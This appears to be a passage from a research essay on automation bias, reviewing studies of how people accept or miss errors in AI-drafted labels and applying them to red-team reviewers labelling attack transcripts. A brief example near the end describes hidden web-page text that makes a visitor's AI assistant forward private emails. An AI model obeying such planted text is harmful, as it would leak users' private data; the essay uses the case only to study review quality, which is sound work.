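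Students given drafts from the fixed model accepted 73 per cent of them in the first round and 72 per cent in the second. Those given drafts from the retrained models accepted 68 and 69 per cent. Acceptance barely changed as the students got used to the drafts, and the team concluded that they remained critical. In the fixed-model group alone, students moved 99 tweets from "comment" to "unrelated", changed 101 "support" drafts to "unrelated" or "comment", and gave a stance to 88 tweets the model had labelled neutral. They made these corrections even though accepting a draft took no action, while changing one meant clicking on it and picking another label from a list.

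The model's mistakes help explain the corrections. One tweet reported that Naomi Campbell had worn a protective suit on a trip, and another joked about a Hamburg bar that had finally fitted a working door lock. The model labelled both as comments on government measures, apparently because they contained words such as "measures". Anyone who reads such a tweet can see the mistake, much as anyone who looks at a table can see a wrong digit, so the two experiments may conflict less than they seem.

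There is also less evidence here about undercorrection than one might expect from the number of corrections. Only 60 of each student's 200 tweets had an expert label, and those 60 came from the 200 tweets used to train the model. In the fixed-model group, 97 per cent of the model's drafts on those 60 were right, which leaves about two wrong drafts per student. Nobody knows how many wrong drafts the students accepted on the 140 fresh tweets, so a steady acceptance rate is compatible with a steady rate of missed errors.

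On the expert-labelled tweets, students sometimes overruled correct drafts. Students in the fixed-model group got 91 per cent right but would have got 97 per cent by accepting every draft, so they rejected between 6 and 9 per cent of the correct ones. The drafts still helped them a great deal, since students without drafts got only 71 per cent right.

One student in the retrained group averaged less than a second per tweet and accepted nearly every draft. Beck, Lee and colleagues removed that student's labels, which is sensible for a dataset but also removes the clearest case of over-acceptance from the results. The student was one in 14 of the students who saw drafts. A red team with fourteen reviewers would have to identify such a person from response times rather than acceptance rates.

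### Whether expertise protects

Crowdworkers and students are not the people whom a careful red team would choose. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments with AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations, and tried to work out why some found automation bias and others didn't. Nine studies found it and four did not. Most of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks that meant nothing to them, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or used experts on tasks unlike their own work. In three others, experts did a task from their real jobs, and there the evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also had experts doing work that fitted their jobs. (The tally is a little loose: the three types add up to ten studies, and the list of nine includes one twice.)

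Ziadeh and Knoche think that motivation is a large part of the explanation, because people with no stake in a task do the minimum. But the experts in these studies also differed from the crowdworkers in their knowledge and their tasks. Many of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something in front of them. The emissions results point more towards knowledge, since a bonus had no effect and most participants missed errors that required an understanding of the rules. Beck's dissertation recommends expert review for such errors.

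Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module, draws on a preregistered experiment from June 2026 by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, who measured whether teachers corrected wrong grades from an AI. The module treats the result as a documented blind spot among people doing a task very close to their daily work.

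### Which kind of error a wrong harm label is

No experiment here planted wrong harm labels on red-team attacks, so the comparison below is an inference. Each type of error in the emissions drafts has a rough counterpart in harm labelling.

| Error in the emissions draft | Share caught | Similar error in a harm label |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong digit | 82% | The fake bank message labelled "animal abuse" |
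| A real value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% | A label that fits the attacker's request, on a task that asks about the model's answer |
| A value that breaks a counting rule | 31% | The fake bank message labelled "privacy" |

I think most wrong harm labels now belong in the bottom row. A capable language model rarely confuses fraud with cruelty to animals, and is more likely to confuse neighbouring categories that only the codebook's wording separates. Qwen3Guard made this type of error when it mislabelled the Arabic defamation prompts, and Llama Guard 3's weak score on the Polish hazard categories suggests the same problem.

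Undercorrection depends partly on the mix of errors. Suppose the 200 wrong drafts in the invented campaign were 40 obvious slips, 40 labels that fit the wrong part of the exchange and 120 misread rules. At the emissions rates, reviewers would leave about 99 of them standing. Suppose a better model then makes only ten errors of each of the first two types but misreads the rules as often as before. The number of wrong drafts falls by 30 per cent, from 200 to 140, but reviewers still leave about 87 standing, a fall of only 12 per cent. Undercorrection rises from 50 to 62 per cent, although the reviewers are no less careful.

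Reviewers of harm labels would probably miss fewer than 69 rule errors in 100. That figure may well rest on a single table, and it comes from crowdworkers who had read three screens of instructions about emissions accounting, a subject few of them can have known. Most adults already have some idea of the difference between fraud and a breach of privacy. Professional annotators, and reviewers who wrote the codebook, should do better still. Reviewers can also see the evidence in the transcript, and Ziadeh and Knoche note that people can often judge a recommendation about a text just by reading it.

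The same review gives reasons to expect reviewers to miss wrong labels. Reading large amounts of text is tiring, and tired people tend to look only at what the AI has pointed out. People also rely on the AI most when the evidence is mixed, and hardly at all in extreme cases. Borderline attacks are mixed cases almost by definition, and a model is also most likely to misapply the codebook to them.

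A team could measure how often its own reviewers leave wrong labels standing by planting errors, as Beck and colleagues propose for future experiments. It would take attacks whose labels its experts have settled, attach draft labels that break a particular codebook rule, and mix them into the ordinary queue. If reviewers missed 69 per cent of 50 planted rule errors, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, easily small enough to distinguish that rate from the 18 per cent that participants missed when a digit was wrong. The planted errors should be ones that the model really makes, because cruder ones would test only whether reviewers are paying attention.

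## Explanations and hints shown to people who judge hateful text

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, planted errors in the advice they gave to people reporting illegal posts. They built an imitation social media site with a reporting form and recruited 450 people in Germany. Each person reviewed twelve posts, ten harmless and two that broke German criminal law, and had to match the illegal ones to a legal provision, such as those on hate speech or incitement. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw one provision highlighted with a short reason for it, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. Participants with help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other.

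When the advice was right, 86.7 per cent of participants who saw a single provision chose correctly, compared with 82.0 per cent of those who saw arguments on both sides, a difference that chance could explain. When the advice was wrong, 46.0 per cent of those who saw a single provision chose correctly, compared with 74.0 per cent of those who saw both sides. Participants did worst when the wrong provision was closely related to the right one and best when it was irrelevant. Similarly, people checking emissions tables caught wrong digits more easily than misapplied rules.

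On the posts with wrong advice, Sekwenz and colleagues gave the wrong provision the stronger argument and often gave the others only thin or placeholder text, yet most people still chose correctly. The experiment can't show whether the counter-arguments or the lack of a highlighted answer protected them, because the two always appeared together. Its accuracy tests also compare only the two groups that received help, so they don't measure how far the help shifted people away from blind labels.

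In a rough comparison with arguments on both sides, a single suggestion raises accuracy by 4.7 points when the model's draft is right and lowers it by 28 points when the draft is wrong. It therefore gives more right answers only if the model is right more than about 86 per cent of the time. Reviewers took a median of 236 seconds per decision with arguments on both sides and 204 with a single suggestion.

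### Arguments written to order

A written explanation can change people's judgment even when the model would generate one for the opposite verdict just as readily. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) used 100 tweets that three earlier annotators had each marked as hateful or normal, with 25 tweets for each possible split of the votes. They prompted GPT-3 to write one explanation of why each tweet was hateful and another of why it was not. Then 2,400 people in the United States rated tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Some saw no explanation, and others read one or both.

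Without an explanation, tweets that most annotators had marked normal received an average hatefulness rating of 3.16, and those marked hateful received 3.96. A short GPT-3 argument that a normal tweet was hateful raised the average to 3.64, and a short argument that it was not lowered it to 2.73. The 0.91 difference between those averages is larger than the 0.80 difference between normal and hateful tweets rated without explanations. Ratings of hateful tweets changed less. A short argument that they were not hateful lowered their average to 3.57, while a short argument that they were hateful made no difference, perhaps because people already rated them high.

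Participants also rated how persuasive the explanations were. The short defences of hateful tweets scored only 2.33 out of 5, but they still lowered the hatefulness ratings by 0.39. Longer defences that reasoned step by step scored 2.79 but lowered the ratings by only 0.15, which was not statistically significant. The averages may hide a few readers who were persuaded while the rest were not. Even so, a team can't judge how much an explanation influences its reviewers by asking them how persuasive it is.

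Wang and colleagues' headline result is weaker. They report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20 per cent of the tweets, but they counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority of three people who had read an explanation differed from the majority of three others who had not. Two panels of three would often differ even without explanations. If two in three people leaned towards the usual verdict on the 50 tweets that had split the annotators, and nine in ten did on the other 50, two such panels would reach different verdicts on about 22 of the 100 tweets. Wang and colleagues ran only one round without explanations, so they could not measure this background disagreement. The shift in average ratings is better evidence, because ratings moved in the direction the explanation argued for.

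Showing both arguments side by side left the average ratings almost unchanged. The step-by-step versions also produced fewer changed verdicts than the short ones, but they averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who rated tweets with them didn't scroll to the end. Red-team reviewers who work through hundreds of transcripts would probably skip more. Many labelling tools ask a model for a category and then for a reason, so the reviewer reads a case for one side, like the single arguments in this study.

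### When the reasons are right

Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BiasX*, tested whether explanations could help moderators recognise prejudice that a post only implies. Their 454 crowdworkers chose one of four actions, from allowing a post to blocking it, for each of 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. The researchers picked the subtly toxic and harmless posts from those that a toxicity classifier had got wrong. Some workers had no help, some saw only the name of the group a post targeted, some saw explanations by GPT-3.5, and some saw explanations by two of the researchers.

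| Help shown | Hard toxic posts | Hard harmless posts | Easy posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Name of the targeted group | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-3.5 explanation | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
| Researchers' explanation | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy on the hard toxic posts by 2.4 points and lowered it on the hard harmless ones by 2.1, so they made almost no difference overall. With about 113 people in each group, the margin of error on the 2.4-point gain is around 4 points, even if every judgment is treated as independent. The researchers' explanations raised accuracy on the hard toxic posts by 7.2 points, more than chance would explain. All three kinds of help, even just naming the targeted group in a word or two, raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15.

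The researchers' explanations were better partly because their writers already knew the answers. An explanation that names a group and a stereotype implies that the post is toxic, so people in that condition always saw the right verdict. On the hard toxic posts, only 60 per cent of GPT-3.5's explanations implied the right verdict. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same. GPT-3.5 explained it as a harmless joke about two unrelated sites, and the share of people who judged the post correctly fell from 55.4 per cent without help to 39.8 per cent. On a post that denied a transgender woman's gender, GPT-3.5 identified the prejudice, and the share rose from 39.7 to 60.2 per cent.

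People did not always follow the explanations. Counting only whether they judged a post toxic or not, they were right on the hard toxic posts 64.1 per cent of the time with the researchers' explanations, which were always right, and 56.4 per cent with GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5's right explanations helped as much as the researchers' did, people must have been right about 45 per cent of the time when its explanations were wrong. That is close to the 46 per cent in Sekwenz's experiment, though the tasks differ and this may be a coincidence. On the same assumption, people would be right about 60 per cent of the time with explanations that were right on 80 per cent of these posts, the accuracy Zhang and colleagues cite for GPT-4.

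### Cues that carry no information

These experiments do not show whether a cue helps through its content or only by making people read more carefully. Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Hate Explained*, separated the two by pairing each cue with a random version. In seven settings, 100 people each judged whether about 63 short texts were hate speech. A smaller model, trained on texts that GPT-4o had tagged, highlighted passages for the participants. Some highlights marked the intent of a passage, such as a threat or an insult to a group, and others marked mentions of a social group. A third cue was a classifier's probability that the text was hateful.

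| Cue | Accuracy, real cue | Accuracy, random cue | Seconds per text, real | Seconds per text, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent highlights | 79% | 66% | 33 | 38 |
| Group highlights | 68% | 64% | 34 | 40 |
| Model probability | 71% | 67% | 32 | 34 |

People without any cue were right 67 per cent of the time and took 27 seconds per text. The 12-point gain from real intent highlights must have come from their content, because random highlights produced no gain. But an intent highlight is close to a label, because a passage marked as a threat against a group is nearly always hate speech. Group highlights don't imply a label, and they barely helped, which fits the result for group names in *BiasX*.

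Random highlights added 11 to 12 seconds per text but lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. This loss is small compared with the effect of a wrong written reason, probably because people could see that the highlights were wrong. They rated random intent highlights 2.69 out of 5 for helpfulness and real ones 3.81. People can easily notice when a highlighted word is irrelevant, but an argument that GPT-3 wrote for a particular tweet at least refers to what the tweet says.

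Participants could not spot the random probabilities in the same way, since they rated the model's apparent confidence at 3.12 with random numbers and 3.08 with real ones. Their accuracy with random numbers matched that of people with no cue. They may have ignored the numbers, or followed them to right and wrong answers equally often. A reviewer can check a highlighted passage against the transcript, but has no similar way to check a note that the model is 93 per cent sure of "fraud".

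### Hints that are mostly wrong

*A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, Google, 2022) describes a system that gives hints to the company's video raters. A neural network trained on earlier raters' labels marked stretches of a video that might break a particular policy. The first version showed these hints as line graphs for seven policies. The second filled in suggested segments for 18 policies and let raters accept or reject each one. The study included about 400 ordinary raters and 150 more experienced ones, whose decisions served as the standard. Precision and recall rose with each version.

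Raters accepted 35 per cent of the suggested segments, and 56 per cent of the segments they submitted did not overlap with a suggestion. Deodhar and colleagues interpret both figures as signs of only slight automation bias. They had set the model so that at least 40 per cent of its suggestions should be correct, and they take an acceptance rate just below that as evidence that raters were rejecting incorrect suggestions.

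The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether raters accept the right suggestions. Suppose 40 of 100 suggestions are right. Raters who accept 35 might accept 35 right ones and no wrong ones, or 23 right ones and 12 wrong ones. In the second case, they accept 20 per cent of the wrong suggestions (undercorrection) and reject about 43 per cent of the right ones (overcorrection). The 56 per cent is also partly a result of the design, because the company had hundreds of policies and raters had to find violations of those not suggested by themselves.

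The improvement in quality is more convincing, although the experienced raters may have seen the hints too. Deodhar and colleagues describe these raters as "looking beyond ML-hints", which doesn't necessarily mean they worked without hints. The hints' low precision may have protected the raters from over-accepting them, since people who learn that most suggestions are wrong have a reason to check each one. A model that drafts harm labels is usually set up to be right most of the time, so frequent errors don't remind its reviewers to check.

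### Disagreement without any help

People who review harmful text disagree a great deal even without a model's suggestions. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared three judgments of the same ten comments from the news site AOL. An automated system had marked each comment to be published immediately or held for approval. A professional moderator had then approved or blocked it. The third judgment came from 863 registered users, who said whether they would leave the comment up without seeing either decision or any surrounding conversation.

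The users agreed with the automated system on 64.67 per cent of decisions and with the moderators on 54.31 per cent. Cohen's kappa was 0.19 for the system and 0.09 for the moderators, so chance would produce most of this agreement. The system and the moderators disagreed on four of the ten comments, including both examples of hate speech. Holding a comment for approval is milder than blocking it, which explains some of the disagreement. The moderators were also checking comments that the system had already sorted, so they may have known its decisions.

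The users' reasons explain some of the disagreement. In 38.2 per cent of the cases where they left a comment up, they said it wasn't toxic. In another 34.8 per cent, they agreed it was toxic but thought removal went too far. These users read the comment differently or had a different threshold for removal, and neither counts as an error unless someone has the authority to set the definition.

Barnoy also found that when users removed a comment and chose one of five categories as the reason, their choice matched the researchers' only 60.7 per cent of the time. A red team can probably reduce this disagreement with a detailed codebook and training. The Polish annotators agreed closely, though they had started from a classifier's labels.

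Coded language also makes prejudice harder to recognize. The Alabama joke contains no offensive word, so a reader who doesn't know the stereotype about people from Alabama won't see the prejudice in it. A model's explanation helps most on posts like this one, but these are also the posts where a reviewer is least able to check it.

The evidence on whether raters' backgrounds matter is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that more liberal participants were more accurate than conservative ones on all three types of post. The researchers set the correct answers using their own definition of toxicity, so part of that gap may reflect how far participants shared the definition. In Barnoy's data, age, gender, education, ethnicity and activity on the site explained at most about 3 per cent of the variation in whether users sided with the system or the moderators. He did not measure politics, the characteristic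 that mattered most in *BiasX*.

Reviewers may also want help because the material is unpleasant. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a tool that rewrites hateful comments in softer language before a moderator reads them. In a test with 80 people acting as moderators for an invented news site, participants saw the softened comments as less severe, but their accuracy did not suffer. Their mood and tiredness did not improve, although many felt that the tool shielded them. The drop in perceived severity matters for red teams that record how serious an attack was as well as its type, because a reviewer who reads a model's polite summary of a transcript would probably underrate the attack's severity.

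### Conversations with a chatbot

In the experiment closest to red-team review, *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) asked 232 people whether 28 recorded conversations between people and a chatbot were toxic. It counted the majority verdict of a large pool of earlier raters as correct. Participants always saw the verdict of one demographic group within that pool. For a quarter of the conversations, they saw nothing else. For another quarter, they also saw a prediction from a model trained to match the majority. For the third quarter, they also saw written cues from a version of the language model Qwen3-8B trained to point out signs of toxicity that the group's verdict did not already reflect. For the last quarter, the cues came from an older method.

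People were right 49.8 per cent of the time when shown only the group's verdict and 48.2 per cent when also shown the model's prediction. They were right 60.9 per cent of the time with written cues from Qwen3-8B and 48.0 per cent with cues from the older method. The prediction carried more useful information than any other kind of help, so people must have made poor use of it, which is the opposite of over-acceptance. In Sekwenz's experiment, by contrast, one suggested provision with a reason led people towards wrong answers. The reason may be what makes people follow a suggestion, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

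Every participant saw a verdict, and accuracy near 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question is about what guessing would give. The conversations may have been hard to judge, or the crowdworkers may have applied a different standard from the earlier raters.

No known controlled test on red-team transcripts compares harm labels that reviewers give after seeing a model's draft with labels they give blind, although a developer may have run one privately. Unlike in these experiments, reviewers in such a test would choose among a dozen or more categories instead of answering yes or no. The transcripts would also contain attackers' arguments, because attackers often present a request as fiction or research. If the labelling model accepts such a pretext, the reviewer will read it twice, once in the transcript and again in the model's written reason.

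## Labels the model left out

The victim of the fake bank message is an elderly customer. If the codebook has a category for attacks on vulnerable people, the draft label "fraud" is correct but incomplete. A reviewer who accepts it makes an omission error, even if she checks everything on the draft, because nothing on it is wrong.

Models often leave labels out, as the TikTok labelling model did with sexually suggestive videos. AI products that draft medical notes from recorded consultations also omit information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of such notes in which omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors.

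### Counting the labels people fail to add

The effect of drafts on omissions is the difference between two rates, both taken from transcripts whose drafts lack a label X:

share on which blind labellers assign X − share on which reviewers add X

Suppose 100 attacks in a campaign target vulnerable people, and the model's draft labels include that category for 40 of them. Of the other 60, people who label blind assign the category to 42 (70 per cent), while reviewers who see the drafts add it to 27 (45 per cent). The reviewers miss 33 labels, but blind labellers miss 18, so the drafts account for about 15 of the reviewers' misses. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points because there are so few attacks.

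A team that compared total label counts would hardly notice the loss. If reviewers accept the category on all 40 attacks where the draft includes it, they finish with 67 labels, compared with 70 for blind labellers at the same 70 per cent rate. But all 33 labels missing after review are on attacks where the model also missed the harm.

The blind rate matters because people leave out many labels even when they see no model suggestions. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators working without suggestions were rarely wrong when they marked a speaker's characteristic, with precision above 0.9 for eight of nine labels, but their recall was often around 0.5. These figures come from texts chosen for disagreement with the model, so recall across the whole collection was probably higher.

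### Why people might stop looking

A model's draft can draw a reviewer's attention to the passages that support its labels. A reviewer who sees the label "fraud" looks for the deception and the request for card details, finds both, and may not consider who the victim is.

A reviewer may also stop searching because she has found something. Radiologists are more likely to overlook an abnormality after spotting another, an effect they call satisfaction of search.

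The task's wording may also contribute, since a reviewer who is asked only whether the suggested label is correct is given no reason to look for a second one. These explanations overlap, and none of the experiments below fully separates them.

### Clinicians and the terms nobody had marked

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to reviewing a set of labels on a text. In it, 18 medical graduates and senior medical students marked the clinical terms in patient notes and matched each to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. Participants first found every term themselves. In the second stage, most participants received notes in which software had already marked and labelled about three quarters of the terms, and they could accept, change or delete these drafts and add their own labels.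 The other three continued without drafts.

The median participant with drafts marked 58 per cent of the terms the software had left unmarked, compared with 74 per cent for the median participant without drafts. The group without drafts had only three people, which makes the comparison weak, but Levy and colleagues could also compare each participant with their own work in the first stage. Participants without drafts improved by an average of 4 per cent on similar terms, while those with drafts got worse by 12 per cent. Only one person found more of these terms with drafts than in the first stage.

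The loss was greatest on terms of several words. Participants with drafts marked a median of 31 per cent of these, while those without drafts marked 64 per cent. All the participants without drafts marked "decompensated CHF" (worsened heart failure), but only half of those with drafts did. The software marked words that exactly matched the vocabulary, so it had probably marked "CHF" already, and readers may have thought the phrase was finished. The bank message is similar, because the victim's age adds something to a fraud the model has already labelled.

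Participants didn't notice the change in their own work. In the exit survey, all of them said the drafts made it easier to mark the remaining terms. One reported double-checking for unmarked parts, but the share of the remaining terms that this person marked fell from 63 to 37 per cent. The size of the drop did not correlate significantly with how well people had done in the first stage, so a team could not avoid the problem by choosing its most accurate reviewers.

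The first stage also tested what happens when the right answer is missing from a list. When a participant highlighted a term, the software suggested ten concepts. For one group, the researchers secretly removed the right concept from a quarter of the lists for harder terms. These participants searched beyond the list 73 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for terms that the software normally couldn't handle. They correctly matched 53 per cent of the terms with altered lists, compared with 76 per cent for the other groups. People seem to search less when they expect the software to suggest the right answer. If so, reviewers could be less likely to notice when a labelling model that usually catches attacks on vulnerable people misses one.

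### Cancers the software did not mark

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast scans. Twenty trained readers examined scans of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and decided whom to call back for further tests. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software missed. When readers caught surprisingly few of these, the team asked 19 other readers to judge the same scans without the software.

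| What the software had marked | Cancers | Called back, with software | Called back, without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cancer itself | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the scans. With those six excluded, the rates for cancers with no marks were 33 per cent with the software and 54 per cent without it. For cancers with marks only in the wrong place, the rates were 55 and 67 per cent.

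The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group with software also called back fewer women of every kind, including healthy women and those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the readers. If the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers roughly measures that part, subtracting it leaves about 12 points of the 21-point gap on scans without marks, and about 3 points of the 12-point gap on scans marked in the wrong place.

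On this reading, the software did most of its harm on scans it left unmarked, which readers could take as free of cancer. An attack that the model labels safe is closer to an unmarked scan. The bank message is closer to a scan marked somewhere other than the cancer, because the model has found one harm and missed another. But *The message matters*, a paper on software that marks possible cancers, cites other experiments in which people missed more cancers than unaided readers did, both when the software left the scan unmarked and when it marked the wrong place.

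Alberdi and colleagues suggest two reasons why readers missed cancers the software had not marked. Some may not have finished searching the scan. Others may have seen an abnormality but decided it was harmless because it was unmarked. A reviewer of the bank message could make either mistake. She might overlook the customer's age, or she might notice it, wonder whether the message targets a vulnerable person, and decide it doesn't because the model didn't suggest that label.

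Earlier evaluations had found that this software marked around 90 per cent of cancers, with an average of about two marks per case. Readers who knew this had grounds to find a scan without marks reassuring, but the researchers had not told them that the software missed two thirds of the cancers in this set. Only ten of the 20 readers returned the questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought the software had missed no more cancers than usual.

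In a larger trial, the same 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the software, which avoids the problem of comparing different readers. The original analysis found no significant effect on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the trial by the skill of the reader and the difficulty of the cancer. For the 44 less skilled readers, the software raised the chance of catching a relatively easy cancer by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled, it lowered the chance of catching a difficult one by 14.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

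Across the trial's 45 easy and 15 difficult cancers, a less skilled reader would catch about 0.7 more with the software, and one of the best readers would miss about 2.2 more. These estimates are uncertain because the researchers defined the groups after seeing the data. Levy and colleagues did not find that better participants lost more, but neither study suggests that skill protects people from this error.

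### Events the cockpit aid did not announce

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. The NASA report by Skitka, which appears to cover the same experiment, separates errors of commission, in which students followed a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they missed an event the aid did not flag. The aid did not flag six of the 100 events, although the instruments showed them all. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

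Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, and students without it missed 3 per cent. This is the clearest measurement of an omission effect among these experiments, because both groups faced the same events and the unaided students missed almost none. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that participants without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the unannounced events but not of all 100 events, on which the NASA report gives students with the aid the higher score.

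Skitka's next experiment tested ways to reduce both errors with 144 new students. Some learned in training that people tend to follow wrong recommendations and miss unannounced events, and learned how to avoid both mistakes. They followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Students also missed no fewer of these events when they had to verify every recommendation, when the word "Verify" appeared beside each message, or when a second crew member helped to watch the instruments. Across all conditions, students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events.

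An instruction to verify a message can't help when no message appears. Asking red-team reviewers to check each draft carefully may therefore lower undercorrection without helping them add missing labels. The failure of the explicit warning is harder to explain, since students were told to watch the instruments even when the aid gave no message.

The cockpit task differs from labelling in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, while a transcript stays on the screen for as long as the reviewer needs it. But a gauge in the red zone is unmistakable, and whether an attack targets a vulnerable person can be a matter of judgment, so unaided labellers will miss more to begin with. That leaves less room for drafts to add to the misses.

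### Asking a second model what is missing

Language models are also much worse at noticing omissions than errors, which matters if a team asks another model to look for missing labels. Fox and colleagues had model judges separately score a correct version of each medical note and a version with one flaw. The judges gave the flawed version the lower score 79 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt design, when the flaw was an added or altered fact. Chance is 50 per cent, and they did so only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when the flaw was a missing fact.

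*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a similar test that explicitly asked models to find missing answers as well as wrong ones. The researchers had deleted two right answers from some drafted answer keys and added two wrong ones to others. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, removed 70.6 per cent of the wrong answers but restored only 10 per cent of the deleted ones. A version about ten times larger removed 86 per cent and restored 37.5 per cent, but it also proposed more than five needless additions to each key that was already correct. Both models missed most of the deleted answers even when asked to look for them, which weakens the idea that wording is the whole problem, at least for models.

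Fox and colleagues had more success when they had the model first list the facts established in the consultation, then check whether each one appeared in the note. This replaced an open question about what was missing with a series of questions about specific facts. Their best version still detected only 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of complete ones.

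The source of a reviewer's checklist probably matters. In a pilot for *Trusting the Tool*, a model judged five or six of 30 pairs of programs correctly when it worked through a checklist from code-analysis software, and ten without it. After completing the checklist, it was more likely to declare the code safe. A checklist of only the suggested harm labels could similarly make a reviewer more likely to approve them. Working through the full codebook would make her consider the categories that the labeling model left out.

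People may spot omissions more easily than models do. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed text with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. These similar rates don't show how much the physicians would have caught without a draft. In the main experiment with human experts and a language model's suggestions, Choi and colleagues studied policy experts and lists of topics rather than labels missing from a single text.

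### Whether drafts free attention for what is missing

Drafts may help reviewers find labels the model left out, because reviewers can accept the obvious labels quickly and use the time saved to look for others. There is good evidence that drafts save time. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, found that experts extracting event details from news reports adopted an AI's suggestions 60 per cent of the time and finished 25 per cent faster. But finishing faster doesn't show that the experts looked harder for details the AI had missed.

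The first stage of Levy's study offers better support. Participants who received a list of concepts after highlighting a term marked 12 per cent more terms than those who had to search the vocabulary themselves. Levy and colleagues think the lists reduced fatigue. But participants in that stage still had to find each term before the software helped. In the second stage, when the software found terms for them, they found fewer of the terms it missed.

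Skitka's results also count against the idea that the aid freed students' attention. Students with the aid did not steer the simulated aircraft significantly better than those without it, and they found the work just as difficult.

Drafts can still increase the total number of correct labels. Levy's participants accepted more than 99 per cent of the fully correct drafts, while the median person without drafts found 89 per cent of the same terms. Drafts therefore added about 10 points on terms the software covered and lost 16 on terms it missed. At these rates, drafts increase the number of terms found if the software covers more than about 62 per cent of them (16/26). The software in the experiment covered 76 per cent, which explains why participants with drafts found slightly more overall.

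A harm-labelling model may cover far less; Chen's had a recall of 22.1 per cent. If reviewers behaved as Levy's participants did, drafts with that coverage would lower the share of labels found from about 77 to 67 per cent. The rates for harm labels could be quite different, but the calculation shows why drafts can help reviewers with one category and hinder them with another.

### Harms that may never come to light

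A cancer that a reader misses usually grows until another test finds it. The larger mammography trial included 20 cancers that screening had missed and doctors found later, so the researchers knew which decisions were wrong. Red-team transcripts don't get this kind of follow-up. Once a reviewer approves "fraud" on the bank message, nobody has a reason to open it again, and the missing category may be noticed only if somebody relabels the collection or real attacks on elderly people get past the safety filter.

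Harm labels also can't be checked against a definitive test like a biopsy. If experts disagree about whether an attack on an elderly customer counts as targeting, part of a measured omission effect will come from the unclear boundaries of that category.

Codebook size could make omissions more or less likely. Levy and colleagues note that participants could tell the software was showing them only a selection because the vocabulary was so large. Google's video raters were in a similar position, since they received hints for only a few of the company's policies. With a codebook of 12 categories, a reviewer could easily assume that the model had considered and rejected the other 11. She could also check all 11 in a minute or so, if the task gave her a reason to.

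## Cluster names and category lists drafted by a model

A reviewer with an existing codebook can compare a transcript with every category in it. When a model drafts the categories, either as names for clusters of attacks or as a list that will become the next codebook, the reviewer can compare the draft only with the transcripts, and she usually reads just a few of them.

### Why a broad name is easy to approve

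Suppose a program has grouped 40 attacks into one cluster. Twenty-four ask for a named person's address or phone number, nine ask how to get into someone else's account, and five ask how to read a partner's messages. The other two ask for hidden web-page text that makes a visitor's AI assistant forward private emails. A model names the cluster "attempts to obtain private information".

The name is accurate for all 40 attacks, but it hides the two that a safety team most needs to hear about. Those two work through another AI system, and a single page could affect thousands of people who only opened it. A reviewer who reads five attacks at random has a 24 per cent chance of reading at least one of them. She would have to read 12 for an even chance and 31 for a 95 per cent chance. Even if she reads one, her task is to decide whether the name fits, so she would be right to accept it.

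A reviewer can catch a wrong label on a single attack by comparing it with the transcript beside it, but a cluster name that is too broad still fits every transcript in the cluster. "Harmful requests", for example, would fit every cluster in the campaign. To notice this, the reviewer has to check whether the name would also fit attacks in other clusters, or whether some members need a different defence. If the model drafted the name from a sample of typical members, the sample may have left out the unusual ones.

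A missing category is harder to notice than a missing label. If the draft labels for the bank message omit "targets vulnerable people", another reader may still notice the elderly customer in the transcript. But when the codebook has no such category, every attack still gets a label and the percentages still add up to 100, so the results don't show that a category is missing.

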